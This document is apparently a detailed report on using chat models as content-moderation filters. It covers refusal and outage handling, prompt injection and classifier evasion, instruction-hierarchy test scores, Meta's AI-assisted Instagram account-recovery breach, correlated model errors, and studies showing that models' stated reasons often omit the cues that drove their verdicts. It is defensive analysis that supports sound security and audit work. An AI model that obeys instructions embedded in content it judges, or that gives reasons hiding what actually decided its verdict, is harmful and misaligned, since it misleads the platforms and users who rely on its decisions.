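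Most models in BELLS-O had no trouble giving usable verdicts on content moderation, but gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, failed to do so on 19.7% of 1,400 requests. It refused about 224, and another 52 replies were cut off or unreadable. The number of failures varied between 260 and 299 across identical runs at temperature zero. Guard models also write text and sometimes fail this way, though gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did so on only 0.6% of requests.

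When the model refuses to label a post, the software around it must either "fail open", publishing the post, or "fail closed", blocking or holding it. An engineer may set this as a routine default, but it determines what happens to some of the worst content on the platform. On the jailbreak and prompt injection tests, gpt-oss-20b refused 4,827 prompts, of which only 86 were harmless. Most prompts in those tests were harmful, so the harmful share of refusals would be lower on ordinary traffic, but a filter that failed open would still publish the harmful posts that the model refused to label.

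By contrast, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,891 cut-off replies on the same tests were for harmless prompts. It therefore makes sense to hold posts the model refuses to judge and to retry cut-off replies with a higher length limit. The operator can also restrict the model to a fixed list of answers, which prevents unreadable text but may turn a refusal into a guess.

Some suppliers also run their own safety filters, which the operator doesn't control and which can stop a request before the model gives a verdict. Waibl and colleagues counted these blocks as "harmful" verdicts. Excluding them lowers Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate in the jailbreak tests from 14.4% to 3.5%, so many of the false positives came from the supplier's filter rather than the chat model.

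### Outages

A hosted filter also stops working when its supplier has an outage. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers were down or badly disrupted for more than four hours. In its incident report, OpenAI blamed a new monitoring tool that had overloaded the systems managing its servers.

A platform with a million posts a day would receive about 167,000 during a four-hour outage, of which about 830 would be harmful at a base rate of 0.5%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, failing open, or letting every post through, would do as much harm as 16,600 false flags, while blocking everything would produce about 166,000. Failing open does less harm here because an outage affects mostly ordinary posts, while a model's refusals are concentrated among harmful ones. Failing closed is better only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false flag, which could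 be true of content that endangers children.

A staged pipeline has an advantage in an outage if the operator runs the classifier on its own servers. In the pipeline worked out earlier, the classifier would still clear about 90% of posts. Nearly 5% of the rest would be harmful, so at the same costs, publishing them all would cost about as much as blocking them all. The operator could do better by holding the posts with the highest classifier scores and publishing the others.

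### Classifiers and people vary too

Dedicated classifiers can also change over time. Kath and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Perspective's scores shifted enough to alter the ranking of the language models it was used to evaluate. In BELLS-O, the dedicated detector Lakera Guard flagged 16.0% of harmless requests in the first run and 20.3% six months later, probably because its supplier had updated it. An operator that wants a filter to stay the same gains more from running the model itself than from choosing a classifier over a chat model.

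Human reviewers are less consistent than classifiers. Two members of Majumdar's team independently labelled every Bluesky post, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81. They had helped to design the study, so moderators working quickly through a queue would probably agree less. Kath and colleagues report only moderate agreement among people who label implicit abuse, and *xList-Hate* (2026) notes that people's judgments of hate speech depend on their background and the groups they belong to. A chat model that changes 4% of its verdicts may therefore be at least as consistent as the reviewers it replaces, although it would be less consistent than a classifier.

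Repeatability also has limited value if the repeated verdict is wrong. Lu and colleagues caution that a classifier with stable scores can still misjudge the same idea in different words. If users invent a new insult, a classifier may clear it every time until engineers retrain it. Retraining changes verdicts too, but the operator decides when to retrain and can test the new version first.

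## How a chat model can be manipulated by the content it judges

Random sampling and model updates change verdicts by accident, but people who want their posts to stay up also try to change them deliberately, and they can reuse whatever works. Under the fifth premise, a filter must withstand these attempts. Any filter can fail, but a chat model, unlike a narrow classifier, can also mistake the text it is judging for an instruction.

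### Rule and content in one input

A chat model receives its instructions and the post it judges as one sequence of tokens, so text in the post may override the instructions. A narrow classifier doesn't have this weakness because it takes no instructions. The moderation prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* joins a task instruction, a policy and the content. It can also include the poster's username, profile text and recent posts, so the person under review may have written much of what the model reads. Developers can mark where the post begins and ends, but the marks are also text, and the model may ignore them.

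In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt. He warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can therefore mislead. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name, and the software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the agency wants developers to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority, and to limit the damage it can do.

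### Evading a classifier

Narrow classifiers can also be manipulated. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, report that small deliberate changes to a text can reduce the accuracy of leading toxicity classifiers to near zero. They traced much of the weakness to a few attention heads, the small units that a language model uses to relate words to each other. Switching off a single head restored up to 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on altered text for a RoBERTa classifier and 37.3 points for the guard model Llama Guard 2. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points. On one of the two datasets, however, extra training examples helped more than switching off heads. The classifiers were also easier to fool with text about some minority groups than with text about others.

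Guard models can change their verdicts when someone merely rephrases a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six of them on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Paraphrasing flipped 36% to 75% of the labels on texts that a model had confidently called unsafe, but less than 1% on texts it had confidently called safe. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that the unsafe group was small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The difference is still bad for operators, because rewording helps people whose posts the filter has blocked.

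A guard model that scores well on published attacks may do worse on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models and found a gap of 57.2 percentage points between results on public benchmarks and on unfamiliar prompts. The paper recommends Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the best filters in BELLS-O, for known attack patterns.

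Someone who disguises abuse to get past a classifier can change the text only so far, because the target still has to understand it. Prompt injection doesn't have this limit, because the attacker can leave the abusive sentence unchanged and add instructions aimed at the model.

### How often chat models give way

Many of the measurements come from "LLM judges", language models that grade other texts. Like filters, they read text written by strangers and return a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 15 attack methods and 12 models in which the choice of prompt template alone changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Commercially deployed judges were still vulnerable. An operator that edits its prompt to clarify a rule could therefore make the filter easier to attack, and might not notice unless its regression test includes known attacks.

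The survey also cites tests on five models in which attacks on the judge's instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks placed in the text under review. The public can't normally edit those instructions, but employees and suppliers may be able to, so the platform's operator should control who can change them.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separates injected commands from content that contains no command but shifts the verdict by changing the context in which the model reads it. Software that looks for commands can catch the first kind of attack but may miss the second. The paper also reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable it is.

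Developers try to solve the problem by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the company running the model outranks the developer, the developer outranks the user, and text from outside tools comes last. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which has 2,688 test scenarios, a model can resist a user who contradicts its instructions and still follow a conflicting instruction in material it has retrieved. The second case is probably closer to a filter's work, since a filter receives a post as material to read.

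OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports hierarchy tests for guard models that read a policy. In the hijacking test, a user message tries to make the model say a phrase that its system message forbids. The table shows the share of attempts that each model and its parent model resisted.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
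|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a hijack | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer forbids | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Withholding a password the developer protects | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

Hijacking attempts succeeded 49% of the time against the smaller safeguard model, compared with 36% against its parent. OpenAI had specifically trained both safeguard models to respect the hierarchy. It doesn't explain the lower scores and says more research is needed. However, the larger safeguard model became much better at keeping its system message secret.

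These tests used chat settings, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for the safeguard models, rather than classification, so they don't measure how often an instruction hidden in a post would change a verdict. To measure that, an operator would have to run the same harmful posts with and without embedded instructions and count the verdicts that change. Until someone does, the scores are a reason not to assume that a model built for safety work is harder to manipulate.

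Training can help a lot. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, using new attacks generated during training. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But an attacker can try more than once. If the remaining 5.9% were the chance of success for each independent attempt, ten attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 82% before training. Real attempts aren't independent, and a platform can limit how often someone resubmits a blocked post.

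A chat model can also be persuaded to change its verdict after giving it. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5's accuracy on one hate speech dataset fell from 85.6% to between 38% and 49% when someone disputed its decisions. Users therefore shouldn't be able to argue with the model that judges their posts.

### The Instagram account-recovery breach

An attacker who deceives a model can do much more damage if the model can change accounts than if it can only give a post the wrong label. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

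The takeovers began on April 17, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The recovery system sent password-reset links to email addresses not on file for the accounts. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Intruders could then have read private messages and seen contact details and dates of birth. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, they had accessed.

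Meta discovered the problem on May 31, more than six weeks after it began. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages. A Meta spokesperson said on June 1 that the company had fixed the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

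Meta listed 20,225 people as affected, and the Maine filing gives June 19 as the date of Meta's notices to them. The number of hijacked accounts may be somewhat lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the count of 37 users in that state as an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners.

Meta's explanation, also in the letter, is that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address in a request matched the one on the account. Press reports instead describe hackers tricking a chatbot. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, does so while also quoting Meta's statement. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots can be persuaded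 and tricked, just as human support staff can. But the developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole account-recovery process.

Meta's explanation is more specific than the press accounts, though the company had an interest in defending its assistant. Both explanations could be true, since the assistant could have accepted a request it should have refused and passed it to software that failed to check it. If Meta is right, even a model that nobody could trick would have sent the links, because the model wasn't responsible for checking the address. A working address check would have stopped the links even if the chatbot was at fault. Either way, Meta needed a fixed check between the conversation and the password reset that compares two addresses and ignores everything else the user types.

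Two-factor authentication was such a check, and the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and made affected users pass a security check before they could log in. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company was also reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

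Meta's published guideline, the *Agents Rule of Two*, limits an AI agent to at most two of three properties in a session: reading untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The support assistant seems to have had all three.

### Limits on a filter's powers

A moderation filter can't follow every rule written for AI agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. Taken literally, this would ban automatic moderation, which is meant to let a threat trigger its own removal. Under a workable version for filters, a post could affect only what happens to that post, through actions the operator chose in advance. Suspending the author's account would need a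 separate check. The operator should also send each post to the model in a separate request, so that one user's text can't influence the verdict on another's.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes two broad families of defence: training models to resist injection, and separating the reading of untrusted text from the power to act. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that a basic version of separation, in which one model reads the untrusted text and another chooses the actions, is restricted to simple tasks because the reading model can't pass the raw content back. This limitation matters little for a filter, because the chat model can return one label from a fixed list and ordinary software can then delete the post or send it to a reviewer.

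*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that two guard models, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes wrote harmful material, including disinformation articles, instead of classifying a prompt. Allowing a model to return only "safe" or "unsafe" also prevents this, but an attacker may still be able to make it return the wrong label. If the operator wants written explanations as well, its software should treat them as untrusted text, since they may repeat parts of the post.

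Removing the filter's tools closes off other routes for manipulation. A filter that searches the web reads pages that an attacker may have written, and each search sends information out. Searching can also bring little benefit, as in the GMP benchmark. An operator can also place a dedicated injection detector in front of the chat model, since the best detectors in BELLS-O caught more injections than any chat model. Such a detector may still miss content that sways the verdict without giving a command.

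### Filters with the same weaknesses

Pairing a chat model with a narrow classifier makes an attacker's job harder, because the classifier doesn't follow commands that can change the chat model's verdict. The standard staged pipeline loses some of this protection because the chat model makes the final decision on every post the classifier sends it. A successful injection can therefore clear a post that the classifier scored at 99%. The operator can instead send such disagreements to a person. If a million posts produced 2,000 disagreements, reviewing them at 20 cents each would cost $400.

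How much a second filter helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two filters each miss a share *m* of harmful posts, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of 5,000 harmful posts and that the operator acts if either filter flags a post.

| | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|
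| One filter | 500 |
| Two filters with independent mistakes | 50 |
| Two filters with a correlation of 0.25 | about 160 |
| Two filters with identical mistakes | 500 |

Using both filters catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, together they flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

The correlation of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which compared 15 open models judging the same claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard, agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the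 same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, so buying a second frontier model from another supplier may give less protection than it seems.

Models with different output formats can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with the typed decision model Jev, which returns only probabilities. On the answers where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their mistakes were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The task was grading written work, so the overlap in safety filtering could be larger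 or smaller. A classifier trained on a platform's own past decisions probably shares fewer weaknesses with a language model than another general model would, because it learned from different material.

There is some evidence that model diversity also helps against deliberate attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that having a committee of models vote on a verdict works because models with different architectures make different mistakes.

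The overlap particularly concerns AI companies that use one base model both to answer users and to screen the answers. If the base model can't recognize a certain kind of dangerous advice, it may write the advice and then approve it. Kim and colleagues observed a mild form of this when they used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

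Screening with the same model can still catch some requests that the model should have refused, because chat models often answer requests that they would classify as harmful, as the study before BELLS-O found. But it can't be relied on to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't recognize either when answering or when screening.

Reading models' activations with probes doesn't stop them from sharing mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found that two models' probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, while the models' written answers both accepted 13.3%. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). An operator choosing a second filter should therefore test both filters on the same known attacks and count how many get past both, because their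 separate detection rates don't show this.

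## Whether decisions can be explained, checked and appealed

Some verdicts will be wrong however well an operator protects its filter, so the fifth premise also requires that a person can check decisions afterwards. Suppose the neighbourhood forum's filter removes this post: "The groomer at 14 Mill Lane hurt my dog. Don't use her." The forum's rule lets people give the address of a home business unless they urge others to go there to confront or frighten someone. The removal is a mistake, so the author appeals.

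Chat models look well suited to decisions that must be explained, because they can write out their reasons. The 2024 Just Security article *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* argues that outsiders could audit moderation "far more readily" if people could ask a moderation system how it reached a decision.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

That argument treats four different properties as one: whether the filter gives a reason people can read, whether that reason caused the verdict, whether the operator can reproduce the decision, and whether outsiders can check how often the filter is wrong. The table compares two filters that both removed the groomer post.

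| | Narrow classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reason | Poor: "privacy, 0.91" | Good: a sentence that names a rule and says how the post broke it |
| Reason that caused the verdict | Partial: the score caused the removal, but nobody knows what raised the score | Doubtful: the sentence may omit the real cause or invent one |
| Reproducing the decision | Good if the operator keeps the model and the threshold | Fair with a downloaded model and a full log, poor with a hosted model that the supplier can change |
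| Error rates an outsider can check | Depends on what the operator publishes | Depends on what the operator publishes |

The chat model has a clear advantage only in giving a readable reason. If a classifier returns "privacy, 0.91", the post's author can guess that the address was the problem, but not which part of the rule the post supposedly broke.

An engineer can look for the cause of either verdict by deleting part of the post and running the filter again. If deleting the address lowers the classifier's score from 0.91 to 0.10, the address mattered. The same test works on a chat model, but the engineer should repeat it because the verdict may change between runs even if the post doesn't. The test can also mislead if a post breaks two rules, because the filter still removes the post for one offence after the engineer deletes the other.

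### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by adding a cue that shouldn't affect its answer. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with each of six hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer.

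In 10,276 cases, a written hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases according to one AI judge and in 82.6% according to a second method, so about 17% to 30% of the reasoning texts left out what had changed the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

The 12 models Young tested included gpt-oss-120b, the base model for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, but not gpt-oss-safeguard itself. The base model acknowledged 84.9% of hints overall, but only 16.7% when the hint was that it had given that answer before. A moderation prompt that includes earlier decisions about the same author might have a similar effect.

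Young also used keywords to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but none of the final answers did. Young interprets such gaps as suppression. That interpretation may be too strong, because the prompt told models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it. Either way, an operator that keeps only the final answer could lose the most informative part of the output.

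These rates depend heavily on the wording of the hints. In an earlier experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of less explicit hints, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also objects to drawing firm conclusions from single runs, since a model's answers vary between runs. Young ran each version of a question once, so a few of the switches may have been due to chance.

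Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used a task closer to filtering, in which a model reads text and returns a verdict with a short reason. Six models chose the better of two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. The team then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed the models' choices and how often their reasons mentioned the dates.

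| Model and task | Shift in choices | Reasons that mentioned the dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| GPT-4o, creative writing | 16 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, creative writing | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative writing | 71 points | 0% |

The models tested are old, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Each test also used only 100 pairs of texts. But moderation prompts can contain such cues, including the author's username and profile. If the groomer post came from an account called "RevengeIsSweet", the name might affect the verdict even if the model's stated reason mentioned only the address.

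Asking the model about its decision later may not reveal the cause either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a hint into models' reasoning that led them to leave an expected item off a list. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and sorted the replies by whether the model admitted the hint's influence, made up another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the models tended not to admit the influence.

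### Invented policy text

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can also contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. For the groomer post, the model might cite a ban on negative reviews of named businesses that the forum's owners never wrote. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens.

OpenAI chose not to train the model's reasoning to take any particular form, because it wants people to be able to see how the model reaches its classifications. The choice is reasonable, because training a model to write presentable reasoning could also teach it to leave out whatever looks bad. But the choice also makes the raw reasoning better suited to engineers than to users, who might mistake a rule the model invented for a real one.

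Asking models for citations makes fabrication easier to spot. Majumdar and colleagues had models quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 cited more similar rules on posts where they agreed (rank correlation 0.82) than on posts where they disagreed (0.58). The cited rules may have driven the verdicts, but the same pattern would appear if each model decided first and then found a rule to fit.

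In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had AI judges compare summaries that carried true, false or meaningless labels. The labels influenced both the judges' rankings and their explanations. The researchers then had the judges write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before stating any preference. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them. This made the results markedly less sensitive to the labels.

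A filter could work in the same order, quoting the post and the rule before it gives a verdict. Ordinary software could then check both quotations against the originals. To remove the groomer post for urging a confrontation, the model would need to quote words that urge one, and the post contains none. Quoting first would make the output longer and, as tests of reasoning filters showed, make the probability for the final verdict less useful.

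### When a wrong reason helps and a true one doesn't

A filter's stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict, because people can dispute it in a way they can't dispute a score of 0.91. If the reason is that a post "urges people to go to 14 Mill Lane", the post's author can point out that it doesn't, and a reviewer can confirm this in seconds.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly accepts that a plausible reason can help people communicate, label data or form hypotheses, but argues that it isn't evidence of what drove a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, in which case low acknowledgement rates exaggerate how often reasoning is unfaithful. It also notes the opposite error, in which a model repeats a hint but bases its answer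 on something else.

This defence works best when the stated reason is visibly wrong. If the username decided the verdict but the explanation gives a plausible reading of the address rule, the reviewer will check that rule and may uphold the removal. A platform that cares about appeals should therefore have reviewers read the post and the rule before the model's explanation.

An explanation can also fail the user by giving a true but incomplete reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how well 20 models explained decisions made by fixed rules on computer access and US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which alone disqualified it. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. If the family acted on this explanation by reducing its assets and reapplying, it would be refused again.

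When several separate reasons applied, a person who changed only the facts cited would have been refused again in 37% of the cases where the explanation fully stated at least one true reason. Changing the cited facts could reverse the decision in 92–99% of these cases for the strongest commercial models, compared with 23–70% for small open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. Asking for every rule that applied raised this rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%.

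These were benefit and access rules, but the same thing could happen to someone who removes an address from a post and then has the new version taken down for an insult. Organizations should prompt the moderation model to list every rule the post broke, although models often have trouble listing them all when a policy is long.

The experiment is also relevant to platforms that keep a classifier but have a chat model write the notices to users. The chat model explains a decision it didn't make, possibly without seeing the rules. When Arunkumar V withheld the rules from Gemma 4 31B, the share of its explanations that could lead to a different decision fell from 97% to 58%.

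### What a decision log must hold

To rerun the removal of the groomer post, the forum needs to have saved everything that could have affected it.

| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Content | The exact post, and any images, username, profile or earlier posts the model received |
| Policy version | The wording of the address rule on that day |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including examples and any past cases the software added |
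| Model version | The supplier's version name, or a copy of a downloaded model |
| Settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit, reasoning level and threshold |
| Output | The verdict, score, explanation and any reasoning the supplier makes available |
| Action | What happened to the post, when, who or what decided, and the result of any appeal |

A classifier's log can be shorter, because a classifier has no prompt and its policy is fixed in the trained model. In a staged pipeline, the log should also include the classifier's score, or nobody can tell why the post was sent to the chat model.

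A complete log shows what the model returned at the time, but the operator may not be able to reproduce that result, because a hosted model's verdict can vary with server load and the supplier may retire the model. If the model is still available, the operator can run the post through it 20 times for about a cent at the price used earlier. If the filter removes the post in 11 of those runs, the post was borderline, and the reviewer should give the original verdict little weight.

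Logs also help settle who has to fix a mistake. *Policy-as-Prompt* points out that a bad verdict may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both, while policy writers, prompt engineers and the supplier each control only part of the system. The forum can rewrite the address rule more clearly and run the post through the model again. If the post consistently passes under the new wording, the old wording was probably at fault.

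The paper proposes a "prompt genealogy", a history of every edit with the reason for it, but raises the concern that documenting every minor change would be too much work. Its experiment supports recording them all, because two versions of a prompt with the same policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, gave different verdicts on some of the same requests even though both were about 79% accurate. Version-control software can save each edit automatically, so people would only need to write down the reason.

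### Error rates that outsiders can check

Even a perfect log covers only one decision at a time. To find out how often a filter is wrong, an outsider needs a random sample of decisions and the posts they applied to.

Outsiders can check Bluesky's moderation because the platform publishes its users' posts and its own moderation labels as open data streams. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels from these streams in 2025. They sampled 1,000 labelled posts, spread evenly over nine kinds of label, and judged 83.7% of them to be real violations. In a random sample of all posts, Bluesky had labelled only 12% of those they considered unsafe. The check would have worked equally well whether a classifier, a chat model or a person had made the decisions.

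Most large platforms publish totals instead, which can be very misleading. Suppose a platform removes 7,735 posts, 2,985 of them harmless, like the better filter in the first worked example. If one in ten of the wronged authors appeals and wins, the platform reverses about 300 removals. It could then report an error rate of 4% when 39% of its removals were wrong. An outsider given the text of about 370 randomly chosen removals could estimate the true figure to within about five percentage points. Estimating how many harmful posts the filter missed would take a much larger sample of the posts it cleared.

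### EU rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers three of the four meanings of auditability, at least in part. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post to tell the author why and whether it used automation. Article 15 requires yearly reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 15 and 20, but the neighbourhood forum would still have to give reasons if it operated in the EU.

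A chat model makes it easier to write statements of reasons, which Article 17 requires to be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible". A sentence about the groomer's address comes closer to meeting that standard than a category and a score. But the platform must also state the facts it relied on, so a fluent explanation unrelated to the verdict arguably wouldn't comply, and the author would have no easy way to tell that it was unrelated.

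The Act also requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database, which has collected them from all designated services since February 2024. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of the statements refer to the platform's own terms rather than a law. They also cite research that found that nearly half of the platforms studied gave no meaningful information beyond a mandatory category, and that the written explanations were often formulaic.

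The design of the database may be partly to blame. Ranucci and colleagues point out that any post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the catch-all category almost every time. The database also leaves out the posts themselves, for privacy reasons. TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, but nobody can tell from the database whether TikTok removes too much, X removes too little, or both.

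Chat models could fill such a database with more detailed explanations, but outsiders couldn't verify them without the posts. The duty to involve staff in appeals is likely to matter more to someone whose post a filter has wrongly removed. It also limits how far a platform can cut its review teams in the EU. Meta's employees have complained that users struggle to reach anyone who can correct a mistake, and in the EU such complaints would raise a legal question.

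### Rules for banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their guidance on banks' models. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its output with actual outcomes, monitor it and keep adequate documentation. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. The same principles apply to bought models, even if the supplier withholds the code. According to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, every major bank uses this framework, including for fraud detection.

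A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a narrow classifier that scores payments for fraud but not a chat model that does the same job. This is odd because the chat model is usually harder to validate and reproduce. Under the same footnote, banks are still expected to apply their own governance to excluded tools, and it makes sense to hold both models to the same tests.

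The practical difference may be small, because the guidance isn't binding. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three agencies, announced plans to issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

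Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The fraud exemption fits a narrow fraud classifier better than a chat model, which can do many other jobs. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which suppliers of multi-purpose systems would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or meet the high-risk duties themselves. A bank that used one chat model for both fraud checks and credit scoring couldn't rely on the exemption for credit scoring.

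### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into language models in moderation on October 1, 2026. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) invites evidence on how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when the models should pass cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. The resulting report will offer guidance to all companies, not just Meta.

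The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, which probably few other outsiders have seen. But the access is confidential, so the inquiry may produce better-informed advice without letting anyone else check Meta's error rates.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, said in submitted evidence that it expects language models to improve explanations to users but is concerned about coded language. One of its examples is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar.

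An example like this shows why a readable reason is useful, though not how often a filter misses such posts. If a chat model cleared the video and described the emoji as a drink, a reviewer would know what the model got wrong and could add the code to the policy. A low score from a classifier wouldn't tell the reviewer what to fix.

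## Payment fraud and scams

Most of the evidence so far comes from posts, messages and requests, which suit language models because they are text. Replacing a classifier with a chat model is harder to justify for card payments, because they are mostly numbers and codes and the bank has to accept or decline each one while the customer waits. It should be easier to justify for text about payments, such as a scammer's messages or the file on a suspicious shop.

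### From purchase to decision

Suppose someone buys $400 headphones online at three in the morning, on a phone the cardholder has never used. Software first turns the purchase into features: the amount, the type of shop, whether the device is new, how the price compares with the cardholder's past purchases, and how many times the card has been used to pay in the last hour.

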